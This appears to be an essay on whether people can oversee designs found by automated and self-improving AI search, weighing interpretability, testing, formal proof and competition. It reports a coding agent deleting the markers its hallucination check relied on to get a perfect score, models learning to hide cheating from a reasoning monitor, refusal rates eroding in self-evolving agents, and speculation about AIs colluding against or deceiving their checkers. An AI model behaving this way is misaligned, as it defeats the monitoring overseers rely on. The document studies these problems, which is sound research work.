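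Experiments on agents that improve themselves support the worry about indirect incentives. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent work through three rounds of software tasks and store the strategies it learned. The tasks had nothing to do with harmful requests, yet the agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% when it could use the stored strategies, and the success rate of such requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Every model they trained on its own generated data also became less safe. These agents were still working towards fixed tasks, so they weren't fully open-ended. The results show that approving an agent before it starts improving itself isn't enough, but they don't show how much performance a team would lose by preventing the change.

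*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Over 80 rounds, the share of software-repair tasks it solved rose from 20% to 50%. Every version ran under a strict time limit and in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can affect. No version ran without these controls, so we can't tell whether they lowered the result.

The system also kept an archive of earlier agents and recorded which agent had produced which. The archive made oversight easier because people could use it to review and undo changes. It also improved performance, since the search did worse when it kept only the latest working agent.

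In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended this system so that the agent could also rewrite the part of its program that proposes improvements. They then froze or removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The two tasks were to predict whether conferences would accept research papers and to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the median test scores from five runs of 100 rounds each.

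| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement process fully editable | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Improvement process frozen in its simple initial form | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Original system, with fixed instructions written for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Original system, with fixed instructions that people adapted to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Fully editable, but without the archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

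Freezing the simple initial version lowered performance a lot. Part of that loss arose because the first agent scored zero on paper review only for not giving its answers in the required format, which a programmer could probably fix in minutes. When people adapted the fixed instructions to each task, the gap from the fully editable version shrank to 0.12 and 0.024. Neither difference was statistically significant, though a real difference of that size could easily go undetected in five runs.

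Human guidance made the original system far more effective within the same number of rounds. For coding, where people had designed the fixed instructions from the start, the original system reached 30.7% on the full benchmark, compared with 26.7% for the fully editable system. The original also started from a better agent, so this doesn't prove that fixed instructions are better, but it suggests that freezing part of a system need not reduce performance much if people have designed that part well.

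Zhang and colleagues chose these restrictions to study the search, not to make it safe. In their main experiments, even the "fully editable" version couldn't change how it was scored or how the search picked parents. A team worried about losing control would probably want to protect the scoring first. Every version had that protection, so these experiments can't show how much it reduces performance.

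## Why ask for oversight of discovered designs?

Oversight takes people's time and can lower performance, so a team needs a reason to want it. *Search versus design* (Flint, 2020) argues that people can trust a complex machine only if they understand how it works, and that automated search tends to produce machines that nobody understands. Another reason is that some designs with excellent scores didn't do their job at all.

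### Flint's argument

Flint contrasts automated search with "design", his name for what human engineers do. He calls the products of both artefacts.

Engineers alternate between construction, which is building something from the materials at hand, and factorization, which is dividing it into parts that each have a short description. A programmer might write one long function and then move the lines that find the minimum of a curve into their own function. The programmer then only has to remember that it takes a curve and a starting point and returns the lowest point. Engineers learn how their materials behave by building, so people who divide a system before building any of it tend to choose the wrong parts. Too much construction without factorization produces tangled code that nobody can safely change.

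Flint argues that search only constructs candidates, without dividing them into describable parts. Such division doesn't raise a candidate's score, and nearly all valid programs are tangled, so a search that doesn't reward comprehensibility will almost always return a tangled one. Even if a neural network started out well organised, training would probably make it less so.

He defines what is missing in three steps:

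- A helpful story is a description that is both simple and accurate. It is simple if people find it easy to understand, whatever its length. It is accurate if someone who relies on it won't be harmed or surprised.
- An abstraction layer is an artefact together with a helpful story about it.
- A comprehensible artefact is an abstraction layer built from parts that are themselves comprehensible artefacts, with only a limited amount of construction joining them.

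A network that distinguishes cats from dogs is an abstraction layer, since anyone can use it after reading one sentence about its input and output. But it isn't a comprehensible artefact, because nobody can divide it into parts that each have their own explanation, the way a car can be divided into an engine and other parts, and the engine into its components.

One reader objected that a neural network would count as comprehensible because it consists entirely of simple matrix operations. The limit on joining excludes it, because a network combines millions of weights with no describable parts in between. But Flint doesn't say how much joining is too much, so the definition doesn't settle borderline cases.

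To show why trust needs a story, Flint imagines someone who must sort lists of integers but knows no sorting algorithm, and whose first wrong output will cause many deaths. This person could train a neural network on unlimited, perfectly labelled examples. Even if the network passed every test, the tests would only cover lists up to some length and integers up to some size, and nothing would guarantee that it works beyond those limits. Flint would want to take the network apart, write down what each piece does, and check whether the pieces add up to a correct algorithm. Someone who writes a sorting program by hand has already done most of that work.

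He concludes that companies will be tempted to deploy effective artefacts that nobody has good grounds to trust, because search improves as computing power grows, while the speed of human thought limits design.

### Is testing enough?

Flint says that black-box testing is appropriate only for simple artefacts. Statistics partly supports this view. If a network sorts n random lists without a mistake, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n on lists of the same kind, but the tests give no bound for longer lists. Even after a million perfect tests, the network could still make up to about 3,000 mistakes in sorting a billion lists.

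Whether 3,000 mistakes are acceptable depends on the consequences of each one. A reader of the essay replied that nobody should build a system in which one wrong output is catastrophic. The reader added that the network would be the better choice if the alternative were a human sorter and the lists weren't going to change. Flint conceded that his example was unrealistic, but maintained that an advanced AI system must satisfy some conditions at every step and that people can't confirm this without looking inside it.

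Another reply was that a formal proof can establish that a program sorts correctly even if nobody understands the program. This works only when someone can state exactly what success means, which nobody can do for turning a picture of a horse into a picture of a zebra.

Partial knowledge of a design can also make tests far more informative. Suppose a search may use only steps that compare two fixed positions in a list and swap the numbers if they are in the wrong order. By a theorem called the zero-one principle, a fixed sequence of such steps sorts every list if it sorts every list of zeros and ones. For 16 numbers, that takes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tests, which a computer can run in under a second. Passing them proves that the sequence sorts every list of that length, even if nobody can explain why the steps come in that order. Flint's premise is therefore too strong as a general rule, though the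 proof still depends on knowing what kind of steps the design uses.

Testing is weakest when a design can react to the test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of surprises in evolutionary experiments, including one by Charles Ofria, who wanted to prevent digital organisms (programs that copy themselves) from evolving faster replication. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted those that replicated faster than their parents. Replication rates stayed level for a while, then rose.

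The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Ofria randomised the inputs, but organisms then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication, so some still passed. He succeeded only when he tracked replication rates along each line of descent. Running more of the original tests would not have exposed the problem.

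### Does a search over code already supply the stories?

Flint wrote before researchers used language models to propose mutations. His claim that nearly all programs are tangled is about programs drawn at random. A language model writes code that resembles human code, with named functions and comments, so a system like AlphaEvolve does some factorization by default.

In 2020, one reply objected that search can produce separate parts, as biological evolution has, because a part is easier to improve when changing it doesn't disturb the others. Flint agreed but thought this wasn't enough. Trees have distinct parts too, and biologists have spent centuries working out what they do. People need an accurate description of each part as well as the division into parts.

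Language models now write such descriptions, which Flint calls stories, but they aren't always helpful. A search that scores only performance doesn't reward accuracy in them. In the learning rules evolved by Goldie and colleagues, one comment correctly described a line of code but omitted that the line removed the limit on some updates. Herrmann and Pallez had to run experiments to understand a bin-packing rule of a few lines.

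Rewarding the story as well may not solve this. One reply distinguished artefacts that work because of their story from those that work because an evaluation selected them. An engineer who calculates the load on a beam and then chooses its thickness has used the explanation to make the beam. If a search generates programs with explanations attached and keeps the pairs that score well, an explanation can be false without affecting the program. Flint accepted that such a search would have no basis for telling true explanations from false ones. He thought people would need a process that builds the artefact and its story together, piece by piece.

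Human engineers also come up with false explanations of how things work. Flint recorded his own work for about five hours while he wrote a small program for managing cloud computing projects. When a server returned an error code that normally means access is forbidden, he spent some time trying to fix the login. The code actually meant that the project didn't exist yet, which he confirmed by trying the names of real and non-existent projects. So design depends on tests as well as explanations, and engineers can learn what to correct when a test contradicts their explanation.

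### Automating design

Flint proposes automating design so that it can compete with search and still produce comprehensible artefacts. Researchers could modify machine learning algorithms to produce stories along with artefacts, or study engineers at work and automate parts of what they do. He considers factorization the more mysterious half. He answered the worry that this may be as hard as building general AI by saying that automated design only has to match what search can already produce.

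This requirement should exclude fewer good designs than a limit on size. Rudin's interpretable models are simple enough to understand by looking at them, as a hammer is. Flint would also accept a model that is complicated, as a 3D printer is, if it comes with a clear and accurate manual. He suggests measuring how interpretable a model is to a particular person by the length of its shortest description in concepts the person already knows.

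The essay reports no experiment comparing automated design with search, so how much performance would be lost is an open question. Companies have since taken up similar ideas. In describing *intentional design*, Goodfire predicts an advance in how people create models, comparable to the move from selective breeding to genetic engineering, but the company is describing its own aims.

### Designs that scored well and didn't work

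Flint's sorting example has a real counterpart in the collection by Lehman and colleagues. GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolution and scores each repair by the number of tests the program passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests because it had nothing out of order.

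Reading this repair would reveal the problem, and so would testing whether the output contained the same numbers as the input. It's unclear from the account which of these the researchers did. Interpretability makes such a failure easy to find, but only if someone checks the design.

Peter Krcah discovered that a high score was misleading by watching the designs move. He was evolving simulated creatures to jump, and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some creatures evolved into tall towers that scored well without moving. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some very tall creatures now improved the score almost tenfold. When he watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long pole that toppled over and swung its foot into the air without jumping. He could see this without understanding how their bodies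 or controllers worked.

The structure of evolved neural networks revealed a failure in an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune. The networks had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs, so they couldn't have been identifying the objects. The researchers then found that they had always presented food and poison alternately, and that the networks were reversing their last choice. Presenting the objects in random order fixed the problem. Testing the networks that way would also have exposed it, but the researchers had to know about the pattern before they could think of that test.

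Lehman and colleagues selected striking cases from 90 submissions, so their collection doesn't show how often searches fail in this way. Bäuerle and colleagues found that the mathematicians using AlphaEvolve often had problems with gamed scores. An AI critic reviewed each experiment before it started and was good at identifying common loopholes, but programs often found others during the run.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

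The original Gödel machine was a theoretical AI that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with benchmark tests, because such a proof is impossible in practice for most changes. Its self-modifying coding agent therefore depends on the benchmark scores being right.

In a side experiment, they used the system to stop a language model from making up tool calls. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote a command and an invented result, such as a list of passed tests, without running anything. To detect this, the agent's code inserted special markers whenever it really ran a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. An agent could earn one point per task for avoiding this and then a second for using tools in every call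 to the model. Its score was the average over three tasks.

Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 by legitimate means, while another reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications. The second agent had removed the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the check found no imitated markers even though the underlying problem remained. The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents because gaming was more common when the agents could see them.

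Zhang and colleagues print the code change, which makes the trick clear, but they don't say what first made them suspicious. Reading the code was practical because they could look at one modification instead of the whole agent. A separate record of tool calls, which the agent couldn't edit, would probably have exposed the problem too.

They relied more on testing in their main experiment, on software repair. They tested the best agent from that run on Polyglot, a different set of programming tasks, and it solved 28.9%, compared with 14.2% for the initial agent. When they replaced the underlying language model with a newer one, the initial agent solved 19.0% of the repair tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. A loophole in one benchmark would be unlikely to produce both gains. The best agent from a run on Polyglot gained less when they tested it on software repair, solving 24.5% compared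 with the initial agent's 20%, so some improvements were probably specific to one kind of task.

### How much of the lost performance was real?

A gamed score makes oversight look more costly than it is. Write "inflation" for the amount by which a design's score exceeds its true performance. Then

apparent cost = real cost + (inflation of the free design − inflation of the constrained design)

Oversight can lower the best score without giving up real performance. If a reviewer rejects the agent that removed the markers, the best score falls from 2.0 to 1.67, but that agent didn't solve the problem, so rejecting it probably loses nothing. With Krcah's creatures, a rule against toppling would have cut the best score by almost 90% without removing any ability to jump.

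Oversight can even raise real performance at the same search budget. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that once a program that exploits the scoring has a very high score, the search keeps choosing it as a parent, and its descendants can take over the population. The paper's system therefore has a second AI agent read the code of every candidate that passes evaluation and bar those that exploit the scoring from becoming parents. If such a program appears a tenth of the way through a search and nobody removes it, most of the remaining budget may be wasted.

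Limiting what the search may change can also help. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a search for ways to balance work among a language model's "experts", the specialised parts of its network. One program scored well by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The search's developers found that gaming was more frequent and harder to spot when the language model could rewrite whole files than when it could make only limited edits. A similar limit made AlphaEvolve worse at finding matrix multiplication methods, so a team may have to accept a narrower search to get reliable scores.

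Other methods can sometimes catch a false score with less effort than reading the program. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), researchers evolved rules for deciding which entries a language model should delete from its working memory. Their evaluator didn't check whether a program kept more entries than allowed, and the search exploited this gap twice. They added the missing check, reran the corrected programs, and in one case discarded the top scorer and reported an earlier program instead. *EvilGenie* (2025) compares several ways of detecting gamed code, including hidden tests, AI judges and checks for edited test files. It finds that the best choice depends on whether people want to limit errors or find every instance of gaming.

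A team that discards a gamed design still doesn't know what an unconstrained search would have found without gaming the score. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg produced properly repaired programs once researchers had changed the scoring or banned certain behaviours. To estimate how much a constraint reduces performance, a team should therefore fix the scorer and rerun both the constrained and unconstrained searches. The same applies to Thompson's temperature-sensitive circuit, because its score was accurate for the conditions of the search but too high for others.

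Some gains hold up under careful evaluation. *Progress over Points* (2025) describes a search for faster ways to train a language model to a fixed level of accuracy. The evaluator used its own data and error measure, overriding any changes the evolved program had made to them. The best program still improved on the previous record by 1.4%, finishing in 172.68 seconds instead of 175.2. A constraint that excluded this program would have lost a real gain. A requirement for readable code might well have allowed it, since the main change was to store only certain large matrices at lower precision, and a one-line comment explains it.

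## What are the arguments against requiring designs that people can understand?

People can oppose requiring understandable designs even if they accept that automated searches sometimes return designs that score well but don't work. Careful trials or machine-checked proofs might catch the bad designs with less loss of performance. Competition might also make it impossible to sustain any requirement that lowers performance, and people might be unable to check the most powerful designs at all.

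### A surgeon nobody can explain

In 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, described on Twitter a cancer patient who can choose between an AI surgeon that can't explain how it works but has a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate. He asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal. If both rates are right, banning it would mean ten fewer cures for every 100 patients.

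*Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* recounts a 2018 interview at a G7 conference on AI in which Hinton discussed whether regulators should insist on explanations. University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* gives one of his examples, that people can read a handwritten digit without being able to explain how they did it. The article also includes a warning that hospitals must validate AI tools, introduce them carefully and assess their impact.

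Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) report in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that the philosopher Alex London makes a similar argument about medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits make up for the lost accuracy.

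Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate diagnosis doesn't necessarily improve a patient's health. The patient's health also depends on how doctors interpret the result, whether they act on it, and whether insurers pay for the treatment. The comparison with drugs supports this reply, because a drug trial measures what happens to patients, and an opaque AI system that has only matched the labels on old scans hasn't passed an equivalent test.

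Hinton's figures are cure rates, so they avoid this objection if they hold for the patients the AI will treat. Suppose the trial left out some kinds of patients, for whom the AI cures only 50% while the human still cures 80%. The AI loses its overall advantage once these patients make up a quarter of the total. A small trial would also leave the size of the advantage uncertain. With 100 patients for each surgeon, the standard error of the difference is five points, so the true advantage could plausibly be anything from about zero to 20 points.

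*Building a house without foundations*, an interview study of intensive care in 24 countries, quotes a physician who expected everyone to be happy with a black box until it stopped working or somebody used it for an unintended case. Another physician saw AI's ability to do things people can't understand as a major benefit. A third, from anaesthesia, described monitors that reduce brain activity to a number by a patented method. A good anaesthetist can also look at the raw signal, and so can question the number without knowing how the monitor produced it.

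Explanations don't always help people notice that an AI system is wrong. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) describes an experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. One group saw only the AI's prediction, and the other also saw a heat map of the areas it was based on.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
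| Followed the AI when it was right | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Lesions detected | 90.4% | 90.4% |

The radiologists with heat maps had higher balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on diseased and healthy cases. Since both groups found the same share of lesions, the gain must have come from fewer false alarms. But the heat maps also made radiologists more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. If the first two rows stayed the same under new conditions, the heat maps would help only while the AI was right more than about 42% of the time. Yet people most need an explanation to reveal the problem when an opaque system has started to fail badly.

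Heat maps are post-hoc explanations, so this experiment doesn't test a design that was interpretable from the start. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that such explanations can't solve the problem of opacity but can still make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions. People sometimes need a justification as well as an accurate decision. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* considers disputes over withdrawing treatment, which often arise because doctors weren't open about their reasons. Higher accuracy might offset an AI system's opacity in these cases, but it wouldn't tell a family that wants to know why treatment is ending.

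The surgeon argument is an argument against requiring interpretability, but it is compatible with most forms of human control. A hospital can still suspend the AI surgeon, and a patient can refuse it. The argument could extend to human control if doctors made an accurate system's results worse by overruling it. In the X-ray experiment, however, the AI alone detected only 71.4% of lesions, so removing the radiologists would have left many more undetected.

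Hinton's question also leaves out an interpretable AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate. He compares a machine with a person, so the ten-point difference doesn't measure C(B), the performance lost to the constraint. If Rudin's claim that accurate interpretable models often exist held for surgery, there would be no dilemma. To test the argument, researchers could search for both kinds of design with the same budget and try the best of each at hospitals that supplied no training data. The argument would weaken if the opaque design's lead in patient outcomes disappeared there.

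### Proof in place of understanding

People may not need to understand a design if a machine can prove that it does what they want. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for this approach in *Provably safe systems* (2023). A powerful AI could write a program and a proof that the program meets a specification. A small, trusted proof checker could then check the proof, without anyone having to know how the AI found the program or the proof.

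The history of the four-colour theorem shows why machine checking is attractive. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found an error. The proof that eventually succeeded has too many cases to check by hand, but in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a computer could check in full.

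Engineers use similar methods on circuits. To check an evolved adder, they can connect each of its outputs and the matching output of a trusted adder to an exclusive-OR gate, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ. A program called a solver then searches for an input that makes any of these gates give 1. If it proves that no such input exists, the two adders always agree. The solver can rule out many inputs at once, so this can work for circuits with too many possible inputs to test one by one, although large multipliers are still difficult.

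A proof covers only the properties someone has written down, and these are much easier to state for a circuit than for a general agent, an AI system that can pursue many kinds of goals in the outside world.

| Design | What people can specify exactly | What remains outside the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Adder | The output equals a + b for every input, within a fixed time | Heat, faults and other physical effects missing from the circuit model |
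| Sorting program | The output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input | Whether sorting was the right thing to do |
| Cooling controller | In a given model of the building, the temperature stays within limits | Ways in which the real building differs from the model |
| General agent | It sends messages only to approved addresses and stops when it receives a certain signal | Whether its advice is honest, or whether following its plan will harm anyone |

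A proof can certify a useless program if the specification is incomplete. A proof that the output is in order would have certified GenProg's repair of a sorting program, which always returned an empty list. The missing condition, that the output must contain the same items as the input, takes only one line to add because everyone agrees on what sorting means. Writing a complete specification for a larger program can be as much work as writing the program, and nobody knows how to write one for "don't harm anyone".

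Proving that a design works can also require understanding something about it. The task of Thompson's first tone detector is easy to specify, but any proof that the circuit performs it would require a model of the circuit's behavior, and no simulation reproduced that behavior.

For ordinary algorithms and digital circuits, people can rely on a machine proof that a design meets its specification instead of understanding the design itself. They still have to understand the specification, but it is usually shorter than the design. Proof can also strengthen human control, for example by guaranteeing that a stop signal works. Researchers could measure how often formally verified designs fail in use, and how many of those failures a qualified reader would have caught by studying the design. If readers would have caught many of them, proof would be a poor substitute for understanding.

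### Losing to competitors

A developer might want an interpretable design but be unable to compete with one. AI researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra money, time, computing or lost performance involved in building a system that reliably does what people want, compared with building the most capable system without that restriction. The competition argument is that developers who accept this tax will lose customers, investment or influence to those who don't.

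Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an extreme version in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He expects that two years after the leading developer can build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so. Suppose the leader examines its system's internal workings, discovers that it is planning to kill people, and refuses to run it. Unless the leader can also build a safe system that stops the others, one of them will run a dangerous system later. Yudkowsky is arguing that detecting the danger wouldn't be enough to prevent it, not that developers should abandon interpretability.

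The argument's strength depends on how much extra computing interpretability requires. Suppose the computing available to every developer grows fourfold each year, and an interpretable system needs k times as much computing as an opaque one with the same ability. The interpretable system then arrives log k / log 4 years later.

| Computing needed, relative to an opaque system | Delay |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 25 days |
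| 4 times | 1 year |
| 16 times | 2 years |
| 100 times | 3.3 years |
| 1,000 times | 5 years |

A developer with a two-year lead could accept an overhead of up to 16 times and still match its rivals. A developer with no lead would fall behind with any overhead, but a delay of 25 days might not matter much. The overhead of 100 to 1,000 times that Gao and colleagues estimated for weight-sparse models would use up any plausible lead. Google's readable Borg rule performed better than the opaque alternative, so readability did not reduce performance in that case.

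Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training language models from human feedback, wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that even if machines automate the human process of scientific understanding, it may be much less efficient than using training to find opaque models. He considered this a serious difficulty, but he was less pessimistic about readable systems than Yudkowsky. He thought progress in language modelling had raised the chance that AI trained to imitate human thought would be economically competitive when AI transforms the world, and he put that chance at about 50%.

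Many current language models write out their reasoning before answering, which might give people an easy way to oversee them, but developers have been cautious about relying on it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), researchers at OpenAI used one model to read another's reasoning and catch it cheating on programming tasks. When they penalised the reasoning that the monitor had flagged, the monitored model learned to cheat without writing down its intention. They suggested that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by not training the reasoning to look good, even if such training would improve the model in other ways.

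In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether models' written reasoning was complete by putting hints in questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. Later that year, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which calls readable reasoning a "fragile" opportunity for oversight. They recommended investing in this oversight alongside other safety methods, since some misbehaviour will escape notice and future training methods may make the reasoning harder to read.

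Competition can also favour interpretable designs. Hatherley and colleagues point out that doctors may refuse to use a black box, which gives developers a reason to build a less accurate tool that doctors will accept. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time without help, and follow a tool's advice whenever they use it. An opaque tool that is right 90% of the time and is used in 40% of cases raises the overall rate to 84%. An interpretable tool that is right 87% of the time and is used in 80% of cases raises it to 85.6%. The second tool might well sell better.

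The competition argument applies to human control as well as interpretability, because rivals can gain from skipping either one. Safety rules that apply to every developer would reduce that gain, but only if governments could enforce them. The most useful measurement is the ratio of the computing, time or money an overseen system needs to what an unrestricted one needs for the same performance. If that ratio stayed close to one as systems grew, competition would be a weak reason to give up oversight.

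### Outputs too powerful to check

Yudkowsky's most fundamental objection is that the requirement can't be met where it matters most. He argues that the first developers of AGI would need to carry out a "pivotal act", an action strong enough to prevent anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. He gives the example of destroying every graphics processor, which he says he doesn't advocate, to indicate roughly how powerful the system would have to be.

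Yudkowsky argues that if people could work out a pivotal act themselves, they could carry it out without AGI. Since they can't, he reasons, the AGI's plan must rely on something they don't know, at least that a certain sequence of actions leads to the result they want. People therefore can't use their own knowledge to predict everything the sequence will do. He concludes that "there is no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and safe to use once checked.

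Yudkowsky's analogy is an air conditioner design shown to people in the thirteenth century. Even if the drawing were correct, they couldn't tell why the air would come out cold, because they wouldn't know the physics it depends on. They could build one and feel the air, but a plan that affects the whole world may not allow a trial run. He expects a mistake with a sufficiently powerful system to be fatal. He adds that a system that understands its situation could choose outputs that deceive the people inspecting them.

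Christiano calls the claim about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He writes that in virtually every field of practical research and development, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. For instance, a customer can measure the speed of a new processor without being able to design it. He also rejects the premise that safety depends on a pivotal act, arguing that AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advancing alignment research or demonstrating the risks convincingly. He expects early systems to tackle large projects by combining smaller tasks with short feedback loops, which would give people more opportunities to check the work.

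Christiano also thinks people could train AI systems to find compelling objections to one another's proposals. Yudkowsky doubts this would remain safe, because sufficiently intelligent systems might cooperate against the people using them. For example, an AI that designs a plan could hide in it a benefit for the AI that checks it. Christiano replies that training can select for systems that compete well, even if they have incentives to cooperate. He thinks it quite possible that AI will become superhuman at research before it becomes superhuman at manipulating people.

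John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, writes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that his main disagreement with Christiano is about how easy it is to check solutions. He thinks Christiano regards checking as generally easy, and that most of their other differences follow from this. People on Wentworth's side argue that the hardest part of checking is often knowing which questions to ask. For example, someone who buys a single-hose portable air conditioner can feel cold air at the vent, but may not realise that the machine also draws warm air into the house by pumping indoor air out.

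Checking a design can be easier than finding one and still not be reliable enough. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 designs for a dangerous task and only one is safe. If reviewers approve that one but also wrongly approve 1% of the others, about ten of the 11 approved designs will be unsafe. If half of the proposals had been safe, the same reviewers would have approved about 505 designs, and 99% of those would be safe. The reliability of an approval therefore depends heavily on how often the AI proposes safe designs. A deceptive AI would make approvals less reliable than these figures suggest, because it would aim for flaws that reviewers tend to miss.

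The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method is easy to check, but finding it took a powerful search. Herrmann and Pallez had to run experiments to understand a bin-packing rule only a few lines long. The AI critic in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues caught common scoring loopholes but missed others. OpenAI's experiment with written reasoning supports Yudkowsky's warning that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches a system to hide them.

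These cases show that the difficulty of checking varies widely even among short pieces of code, so a general rule in either direction is hard to defend. None of them involved a system far more capable than its reviewers planning an action in the outside world. Christiano accepts that people could miss some tampering even if they examined a proposed action for a very long time. He objects mainly to Yudkowsky's confidence and to the idea that safety requires actions of this kind.

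If Yudkowsky is right, neither reading a design nor approving it in advance works, so his argument counts against both interpretability and human control. But it gives no reason to prefer an opaque design. A developer who accepted it would have reason not to build such a system at all.

Researchers could test part of the dispute by planting serious flaws in some designs and asking experts to find them, with and without AI assistance. They would repeat the test with increasingly capable systems producing the designs and hiding the flaws. If experts kept finding nearly all the flaws as the gap in ability widened, Yudkowsky's claim would become less plausible. A participant in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* thought the disagreement was very testable but that testing it would be very expensive, partly because someone has to investigate many cases in depth to learn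 what the original checkers missed.
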